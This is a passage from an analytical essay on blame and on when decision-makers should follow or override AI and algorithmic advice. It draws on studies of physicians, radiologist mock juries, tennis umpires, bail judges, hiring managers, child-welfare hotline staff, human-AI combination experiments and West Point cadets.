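| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians (2023–24) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults (2023) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

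When the AI recommended standard care, all four groups judged rejecting its advice more harshly than accepting it, so O was larger than F. When it recommended non-standard care, the gap was small in 2020 and no longer statistically significant in any later group. Tacconelli and colleagues call those later ratings equivalent, but they had defined equivalence loosely, as a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

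A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives the patient an unusual treatment, so the first two columns combine two possible faults. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates them. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by another 0.68 points.

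The protection may be shrinking. The same calculation for the 2023 US sample gives a gap of only 0.42 points, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed, and attention checks and incomplete answers removed nearly half of the later US sample.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people decided whether a radiologist was liable. In one case, the radiologist missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain.

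| What participants learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who contradicted a correct AI was blamed much more than one who shared its mistake, so this is another case where wrongly overriding the AI drew more blame than wrongly following it. This estimate of the blame for following is only approximate, because the radiologist who shared the AI's mistake may have reached the same conclusion independently, without giving up a contrary opinion. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it.

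The experiment also left out the opposite error, in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm and orders an unnecessary scan. That mistake rarely leads to a lawsuit over a death. When an AI raises an alarm, F may therefore be close to zero and O very large, and the model predicts that doctors will follow alarms they think are probably false. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a member of the same research group, says that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety and follow-up tests as a result.

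There is some evidence that professionals respond to such protection. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Albright, who found that a lenient bail recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk was the same. This is consistent with reputational cover, meaning that the recommendation lowers F in the model because a judge who releases someone on official advice can cite that advice if the defendant reoffends.

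These medical results suggest that an inquiry could judge a leader harshly for rejecting correct advice, especially if the AI strategist had recommended an orthodox plan and the leader chose an unusual one. Applying the results to war is an inference, and an important difference is that the chemotherapy AI was an approved part of hospital routine with no known failures, whereas the AI strategist has just contributed to soldiers' deaths. None of the medical experiments described here tested whether an AI's earlier failure makes rejecting its advice look more reasonable.

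### How tennis umpires responded to public correction

Most of this evidence comes from people who read about imaginary decisions. Almog and colleagues instead studied officials at work in men's professional tennis, using records from before and after the sport introduced Hawk-Eye review in 2006. Hawk-Eye uses cameras to reconstruct where a ball landed. When a player challenged a call, a stadium screen showed the umpires, players and crowd whether the officials had been wrong.

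The researchers compared 109 matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls, so they could count officials' errors in both periods. They reconstructed the officials' original calls, including those that nobody challenged.

If officials wrongly call a ball in, the correction normally settles who won the point. But wrongly calling it out stops a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a second argument.

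Once their calls could be reviewed, officials made more of the mistakes that were easier to correct. For balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell 4.1 points. Officials called 49.0% of all these close balls in, up from 42.8% before review.

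The officials seem to have considered how unpleasant a correction would be, as well as how likely players were to expose the mistake. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who wanted only to minimise public reversals would therefore have called more balls out. If officials weighed each mistake by its chance of exposure multiplied by the unpleasantness of the correction, reversing an "out" call must have been at least one and a half times as unpleasant as reversing an "in" call. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows why the model's O needs both factors.

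After review reversed one of their calls, officials also shifted their later close calls in that match away from the same type of mistake. The shift was larger when they had wrongly called a ball out, by 8.9 percentage points for each additional reversal.

The umpire study shows that people who expect a machine to correct them in public may change which mistakes they make. However, tournaments were not assigned to review at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments with matches in both periods, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance (p = .152). The study also does not show whether F or O is larger, because the officials saw no machine advice before making a call.

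The review system still seems to have been worthwhile. Officials' overall error rate near the line was slightly lower, though not by a statistically significant amount, so they had not become careless. About 14 in 100 calls within 100 mm of the line were wrong without review, compared with about 9 in 100 after corrections with review. But Almog and colleagues calculate that if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a mistaken "out" call, the officials' response would have made review less valuable than one would have forecast from their old behaviour. A military inquiry that exposes only one kind of error could have a similar side effect, and it cannot undo the errors it finds.

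### Rules that could change the incentives

#### Recording advice and reasons

An organisation could require decision-makers to record the machine's advice, their own decision and their reasons. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep part of this record by permanently storing the AI's findings with the patient's images. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

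In the model, a permanent record raises O because it makes others more likely to find out that advice was rejected. That helps if people were overriding too often, but if F is 1 and O is already 3, raising O to 4 lowers the threshold from 37.5% to 33.3% and makes excessive reliance worse. A file that contains the AI's findings but not the doctor's reasons is likely to have this effect, because it gives a lawyer the evidence against the doctor without the defence.

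People may also attract less blame if they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In the experiment that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. The share dropped to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result. A leader could similarly write down a preferred plan before opening the AI strategist's. However, the experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so the second reading alone may explain the drop. Reviewing a case twice also doubles the work, which a hospital may not be able to afford and a commander under attack may not have time for.

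Weitzner considers the opposite approach, in which the manager never sees the algorithm's forecast, so workers would gain nothing by visibly defying it. He doubts that this would work in practice, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its output. Openness discourages overrides if observers treat them as a fault, but encourages them if observers treat them as a sign of skill.

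Records could also include the machine's error rates. This takes little effort, and Bernstein's experiment suggests that it makes jurors more lenient. But it also reduced the share of jurors who found the radiologist liable for making the same mistake as the AI, from half to a third. Including error rates can therefore protect people who followed the machine without thinking as well as those who had good reason to disagree.

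#### Judging decisions on what was known at the time

Another rule would tell investigators to judge the leader's decision by the information available at the time. This is difficult because of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable a past event was. *The Consequences of the Hindsight Bias in Medical Decision Making* describes its role in malpractice judgements. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the radiologist Leonard Berlin explains why instructing jurors may not be enough. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even lay jurors can see it, they are hard to persuade that a trained specialist should escape blame for missing it.

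Reviewers might do better if they assessed the written record before learning the outcome. If this halved both kinds of blame in the first example, from F = 3 and O = 1 to F = 1.5 and O = 0.5, the threshold would fall from 62.5% to 58.3%. The leader would still lean towards overriding, but less strongly. This would not work for a famous disaster, because reviewers would already know the outcome. Judging without the outcome would also discard some useful evidence, since bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. And decision-makers who know they will be judged only on the record will write it with the inquiry in mind.

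#### Legal protection

A law could protect anyone who reasonably relied on an approved machine, anyone who reasonably refused its advice, or both. Protecting only one choice is risky because the right one to protect depends on which already draws more blame. If F = 3 and O = 1, protection for reliance that cut F to 1 would restore the 50% threshold. If F = 1 and O = 3, as the medical experiments suggest for standard advice, removing the remaining blame for following would lower the threshold to 29%. Doctors would then follow an AI that was wrong in seven out of ten disagreements, so they need protection for reasonable refusal instead.

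Full protection for both following and overriding the machine would bring the threshold to 50%, if the decision-maker cared at all about the harm. But the model takes q as given, while in reality someone has to find out whether the machine is likely to be right, and fear of blame is one reason to make that effort. A law that protected only reasonable decisions would keep some of this pressure, but courts would still judge reasonableness in hindsight. It could also leave victims without compensation unless somebody else paid.

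Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting victims first by applying joint and several liability to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can recover all the compensation they are owed from any defendant who is partly at fault. The change would increase the potential cost of careless reliance, and a user who was only slightly at fault might have to pay a bankrupt company's share.

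Their experiment also suggests that such laws have a limited effect on blame itself. They taught mock jurors how different liability rules worked and gave them a live calculator that showed what each party would pay or receive, but the jurors rarely changed their findings of fault in response. A legal rule can therefore reduce what a decision-maker has to pay while leaving people just as angry. This helps a doctor who fears paying damages more than a leader who fears losing office.

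## How to tell a biased override from a warranted one

A rule that protects reasonable overrides is useful only if people can tell which overrides are reasonable. An override is warranted if, given what the decision-maker knew at the time, it had a better expected result than following the machine in that case.

The expected result depends on how likely each side is to be right and how much harm each possible mistake would do. As in the model of blame, let q be the chance that the machine is right in the disagreement. Let A be the harm from following it when it is wrong, and B the harm from overriding it when it is right. An override is warranted when:

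(1 − q) × A > q × B

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, q has to be below 50% for an override to be warranted. Blame does not count here, so a leader who rejects the better plan because an inquiry would forgive the staff's plan more easily has made an unwarranted override, even if the choice was shrewd.

Whether an override is biased depends on the person's reasons for it, so a biased override can still be warranted. Someone who knows that half of a weather model's stations are down has good grounds to reject its forecast, even if they dislike computers and would have rejected it anyway. An override can also be unwarranted without being algorithm aversion, as when someone rejects good advice because of a miscalculation they would also have made about a human adviser.

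### What a good record can settle

Suppose a machine is right in 90% of decisions and a human in 70%, and each decision has two options. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the human is no more likely to go wrong when the machine does. In 100 decisions we would expect:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The person and the machine disagree on 34 decisions, and the machine is right in 27 of them, or 79%. Quoting the machine's 90% record to defend its advice in a disagreement therefore overstates the case, because that figure includes 63 easy decisions that nobody disputed.

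Errors are rarely quite independent, but the two records still limit how often the human can be right when the two disagree. Suppose that in 100 past cases the machine was right in 90 and the human in 70. If the human was right in all ten cases that the machine got wrong, they disagreed in 40 cases and the machine was right in 30 of those, or 75%. If the human was never right when the machine was wrong, the machine was right in every disagreement. The machine was therefore right in at least three-quarters of past disagreements.

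This disagreement may still differ from most of those, because an average can hide different groups of cases. Suppose 28 of the 34 disagreements were about routine matters and the machine was right in 26 of them, while the other 6 were about unusual matters and it was right in only 1. A person who followed the machine except in the unusual disagreements would get 94 decisions right, instead of the 90 they would get by always following it. A record that separates types of case is therefore much more useful than a single score.

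It is also easier to abuse. Six cases are very few, and a critic who sorts the record by season, region and time of day will eventually find some group in which the machine did badly by chance. The grouping is more convincing if someone chose it before seeing the results, or if it also predicts the machine's errors in later cases.

### How far an error should lower confidence

If a machine has been right in 90 of 100 cases, one more error lowers its estimated accuracy from 90% to 89.1% (90 of 101). A person who abandons the machine because of that error alone is overreacting.

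This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an error may be the first sign of a fault that will cause more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the machine is unreliable in the present conditions. If it is, it errs 60% of the time; otherwise, it errs 10% of the time. Before any error, its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%, or 87.5%.

Out of 1,000 such situations, the machine would be unsound in 50 and err in 30 of those. It would be sound in the other 950 and err in 95. Of the 125 errors, 30 come from an unsound machine, so one error raises the chance that the machine is unsound from 5% to 24%. Its expected accuracy is then 0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 40%, or 78%. After two errors in a row, the chance that it is unsound is about 65% and its expected accuracy is 57%, well below the human's 70%.

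| Chance of unsoundness before any error | Expected accuracy at the start | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.5% | 87% | 77% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 78% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 45% |

Abandoning a machine after the same two errors could be biased for one person and warranted for another, depending on whether each had reason to think the errors shared a cause. Participants in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had little reason to think so, because the practice forecasts and the paid ones were of the same kind.

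The table also shows that the number of errors needed to bring the machine below the human's 70% depends heavily on the starting suspicion. One error is enough if the suspicion is above 10%, but even two are not enough if it is 1%. An organisation should ask for this estimate before anything goes wrong, because a person who has already decided to reject the machine can always say they were suspicious from the start.

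Successes under the same conditions count as evidence too. In the 5% example, two correct recommendations after an error bring the expected accuracy back to 87%. People who remember only the failure will reach the wrong answer, even if they are right to worry about a common cause.

Investigating the error is often better than calculating. If engineers find that a clerk mistyped a number and the mistake affected nothing else, the error is weak evidence about the next recommendation. If they find that the machine had never processed this type of case, and the next case is the same type, one error may justify an override.

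### Good reasons that can become excuses

#### Information the machine lacks

The best-known example of when to ignore a formula comes from Meehl himself. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the forecast, because the equation doesn't account for broken legs.

Bishop and Trout's rule in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* is that formulas predict at least as reliably as experts when both use the same evidence. The rule doesn't cover a person who has important information that the machine lacks. But having such information isn't enough to justify an override, because in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the experts had extra information and still failed to beat the formula.

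The extra information has to be strong to justify an override. In the example of the 90% machine and the 70% human, the machine is right in 27 disagreements for every 7 in which the human is right. For the two to be equally likely to be right in the next disagreement, a new fact must be nearly four times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily passes that test, but an impression that an applicant was nervous probably does not. The fact must also be unusual. If the human's 70% record already reflects information of this kind, such as what experts normally learn in an interview, counting it again would exaggerate its value.

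To test a claim that the machine lacked an important fact, the decision-maker can name the fact, confirm that the machine did not have it and, if possible, enter it to see whether the recommendation changes. Someone can later check how often overrides made for this reason turned out well. A vague appeal to context is a warning sign, because every case has some detail that the machine left out.

#### Changed conditions

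A machine that learned from past cases can fail when the world changes or when it stops getting the data it needs. One city's bail algorithm relied partly on interviews with defendants, and the city stopped using it in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews. People could see the problem without waiting for a run of bad recommendations.

Staff can check whether conditions have changed by comparing today's inputs with those used to build and test the machine, and its recent accuracy with its older accuracy. A sudden rise in blank or zero entries is a particularly useful warning because it points to a fault that someone can repair.

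But changed conditions often hurt human judgement too. The machine that has made two errors now has an expected accuracy of 57%, which looked much worse than the human's 70%. If the conditions that make the machine unsound also reduce the human's accuracy to 50%, the two are about equally likely to be right the next time they disagree. People who say that "everything has changed" should therefore explain why their own experience is still a good guide.

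#### Deception by an adversary

A machine's past record is a poor guide when an adversary may be arranging the evidence to produce the wrong recommendation. Job applicants could learn which answers score well on a hiring test, and an army could put dummy tanks where satellites will photograph them. The record dates from before these opponents were trying to fool the machine, or before they had learned how. Most forecasts do not have this problem, because they concern people who do not know or care what data the machine uses.

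One check is to remove the information that the adversary could have planted and run the machine again. Suspicion has some basis if the recommendation depends on one source that the adversary controls, and much less if the machine still makes the same recommendation from evidence that would be hard to fake.

Suspected deception is an unusually good excuse for overriding a machine because a clever adversary would leave no trace, so a suspicious person can treat a lack of evidence as confirmation. But the same adversary may have deceived the human advisers, who read many of the same reports. The adversary could even try to make people distrust a machine that is working well.

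#### Different aims

An override does not necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong, because a machine may predict one thing accurately while the decision-maker is responsible for several. For example, the child-welfare tool discussed below estimates whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. The staff who use it must also consider what the caller has just told them and whether there has recently been another investigation.

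If someone says they rejected the advice because they had a different aim, we can ask whether the override served that aim and whether they pursue it consistently or only when they dislike the recommendation. A stated aim may hide one the person would not admit. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of sentencing in which Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. Judges may legitimately pursue several aims in sentencing, but departures that vary by race are hard to defend as serving any of them.

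#### Rare but very costly errors

An override can be warranted even if the machine is probably right. If the machine is right in 79% of disagreements, then by the inequality at the start of this section, overriding it is warranted when wrongly following it would do more than about 3.9 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it. For example, a doctor might reasonably order a cheap test that a reliable machine classifies as unnecessary if missing the disease would be fatal.

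A short record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a machine causes a disaster in 3% of cases, there is about a 5% chance that 100 cases will pass without one. A clean record of 100 cases therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1% or 2%, which could be far too high if the disaster is large enough.

The person should estimate the harms before seeing the recommendation and apply the same estimates to both plans. The human's plan, like the machine's, may have a small chance of disaster. Someone who compares the worst result of the machine's plan with the typical result of the human's will always find a reason to override. A useful test is whether the person would follow the machine if it recommended the safer plan.

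### Evidence from courts, employers and a child-welfare hotline

Even a careful account of one override may be wrong, so it helps to look at the results of many. When outcomes are known and a person can only accept the advice or replace it, the calculation is simple:

final accuracy = machine's accuracy + good overrides − bad overrides

All three terms on the right are shares of all decisions. A good override replaces a wrong recommendation with a right answer, and a bad one does the reverse. If people override a machine that is right 73% of the time and end up right 69% of the time, bad overrides exceeded good ones by 4 in every 100 decisions.

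#### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

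A judge can be more lenient or stricter than the algorithm without being worse at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge chose less well than the algorithm, and leniency cannot explain the difference.

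Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used their cases to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

The researchers estimate that the judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new offences or only violent ones, so the judges probably weren't reducing one kind of misconduct by allowing more of another. The law in this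 city also allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

**The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants.** They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model's imitation of them, so their extra information was helping, but it was adding noise for the unskilled judges, who did worse than their imitation.

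The unskilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and misconduct did not detectably change. People make a similar mistake when they treat one error in a hundred as proof of a general fault.

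The estimates depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges, although other versions of that extrapolation gave similar results. They also describe the combined effect of each judge's overrides, so a judge who did worse overall may have made some excellent ones. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, a longer record than a head of government will ever have, the researchers considered most individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably who was skilled.

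Public pressure made judges more likely to follow an algorithm, but it did not improve how they used it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges about to face re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often, but misconduct changed little. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly after the election.

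#### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, but hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one counted as an "exception". On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

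The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because the firms spent weeks training people who often left soon afterwards. Among workers whose employment had ended, the median stay was only 99 days. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6 to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

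The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that introducing it lengthened employment by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour and found no evidence that exceptions raised it. This is the right kind of test for a claim that managers were pursuing different aims, though the data covered only about a quarter of the hires.

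They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Those with yellow or green ratings stayed about 12 to 14% longer than the red-rated applicants chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, and that difference could be due to chance. The case against hiring a red over a better-rated applicant is therefore stronger than the case against hiring a yellow over a green.

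The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices hired after a green applicant declined. The pattern remained when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The firms also did not assign exception rates at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

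#### Hotline staff who caught faulty scores

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that people can notice when a machine is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would enter foster care, an investigation was "mandatory", and a worker could decline it only with a supervisor's approval.

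The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong information, often by recording a zero where a family had a history, so some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool had marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked wrongly. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases that workers investigated, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

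The workers did not know about the fault, but they could hear the call and open the records that the tool had misread. They therefore had information that the tool should have had but lacked, which is close to a broken-leg case. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the information and the experience helped, and they wonder whether workers trained after the tool's introduction would do as well.

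This is weaker evidence for overrides than it may seem. The workers still investigated most of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, and they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, except at the highest scores. The researchers also checked the displayed scores mainly against the tool's own corrected scores, so they did not show that workers using the tool did better than a repaired tool would have done alone.

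### Why noticing errors is not enough

A person can be good at noticing a machine's errors and still make its results worse. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a person overrides 4 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. The person is four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, which shows skill. But the 9 bad overrides outnumber the 4 good ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

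To break even with this machine, they would have to reject wrong recommendations at nine times the rate at which they reject right ones. For a machine that is right 60% of the time, one and a half times the rate would be enough. As a machine improves, people therefore have to be much more selective to justify the same number of overrides. This may explain why hotline staff responded sensibly to faulty scores while most bail judges made an algorithm's decisions worse, although the studies' measures differ too much to compare directly.

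It may also help if people look for errors they can check. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people can tell when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat, but are much less reliable at judging which student will succeed or which defendant will appear in court. The hotline staff could compare a score with the family's records, whereas the judges and managers were mostly replacing one uncertain forecast about a person with another.

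### When humans and AI work together

Laboratory experiments give a broader picture because researchers can measure how well the human, the AI and the two together perform on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

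Combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was the better of the two, and better than the human by 0.46 when the human was.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

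| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Both together | Good overrides minus bad ones, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 |

The final column follows from the accuracy formula above. In the hotel task, people did little better than chance on their own and could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. In the bird task, they knew enough to correct the AI, and it helped them with some birds they would have missed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They did not test this directly, but the bird result is hard to explain otherwise, since the AI was no less accurate there than in the hotel task.

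Most of these experiments are from before generative AI became common. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, read them and update the results. The system's latest run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all about generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Human-AI combinations were again better than humans alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). The second gap fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out experiments with unusual results.

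The comparison with the better of the two comes from only 171 effect sizes, since most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The paper is a preprint, and its AI agents may have missed or misread studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a different company's AI check another 30. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results agree in direction.

Both analyses measure average performance on tasks that researchers chose. By that measure, an override policy that gave up a little accuracy to prevent a rare catastrophe would look like a failure, even if it was the right policy. The analyses also average the results of very different experiments, so they cannot show that a particular person should defer to a particular machine.

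An alternative to deciding each disagreement as it arises is to divide the work between people and the machine in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance. But an organisation that decides beforehand which questions its people answer better than the machine can test that belief against the record, which is much harder to do with a doubt that arises only after the machine has recommended something unwelcome.

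## How soldiers and commanders have handled machine advice

Researchers know much less about how soldiers handle machine advice than about how judges, hiring managers and hotline staff do, who override machines in routine civilian work. The closest experiment gave officer cadets a task that a junior operator might do. The other evidence comes from surveys and a few disasters in which people had little time to think before they followed or ignored a machine.

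### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, from which the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

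Participants gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task, and others as still in testing and training. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time, but participants knew only how their adviser had been described.

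Kahn and colleagues hypothesized that cadets might show more automation bias than the public, because they are preparing for fast wars in which machines could provide speed and accuracy. Their competing hypothesis was that cadets might show less, because they study the limits of military technology. They also hypothesized that cadets would show less algorithm aversion in either case.

| | Cadets | Public |
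|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| "Automation bias": switched to incorrect AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
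| "Algorithm aversion": did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds. (Elsewhere in the paper, the overall switching rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap. On either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.)

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow incorrect AI advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience). The predicted rates from their model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

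Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI. About 14% answered both questions on a short quiz correctly, compared with about 0.3% of the full public survey (25 of about 9,000 people). Yet in a model that controlled for whether someone was a cadet, background in AI did not predict who would follow bad advice. If training helps, it may do so by giving cadets practice in making decisions under pressure. Alternatively, West Point may admit people who are harder to sway.

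The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The cadets were 72% male and all attended an American academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, which earned them a few bonus points in a course. AI tools also became much more common between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task did not change and that most people still know little about AI, but people could have become more or less willing to listen to an AI without knowing more about it.

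Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public treated the two almost alike. Officers should consider how well an adviser has been tested, but in this experiment an adviser's described level of testing did not indicate how accurate it was. We therefore cannot tell whether paying attention to it, as the cadets did, would improve real decisions.

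### What the 44% measures

The cadets seem to have shown no less algorithm aversion than the other participants, contrary to the third hypothesis. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. That conclusion depends on what the 44.4% measures, and the figure probably includes many people who agreed with the AI.

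The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. The cadets did 1,180 easier trials in total, and the design gave them AI advice in four out of nine, or about 524. The percentages in the last two rows of the table come from 516 trials, which must be nearly all of those with AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them.

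The figures for automation bias support the same conclusion. Cadets followed incorrect advice in 20 of the 516 trials, or 3.9%. If the AI was wrong in half of the trials, cadets made this mistake in 7.8% of the 258 trials where it was possible. That is close to the 8.3% from the researchers' model, which used only trials with incorrect advice.

The same correction changes the meaning of the 44.4%. The AI was right in about 258 trials, and the 44.4% represents the 229 of these in which the cadet did not switch. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, at 77%, about 199 of those 258 answers already matched the AI's. Cadets who kept an answer the AI agreed with were not rejecting its advice. That leaves about 30 rejections in the roughly 59 trials in which a correct AI disagreed with the cadet.

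This estimate is rough because time pressure may have made the cadets less accurate than they were in practice. But even if their first answers were pure guesses, more than half of the 229 would be cases of agreement. We also cannot tell from the totals whether cadets rejected correct advice more or less often than the public did. That depends on how accurate each group's first answers were, so two groups with almost the same crude percentage can behave quite differently when the AI disagrees with them.

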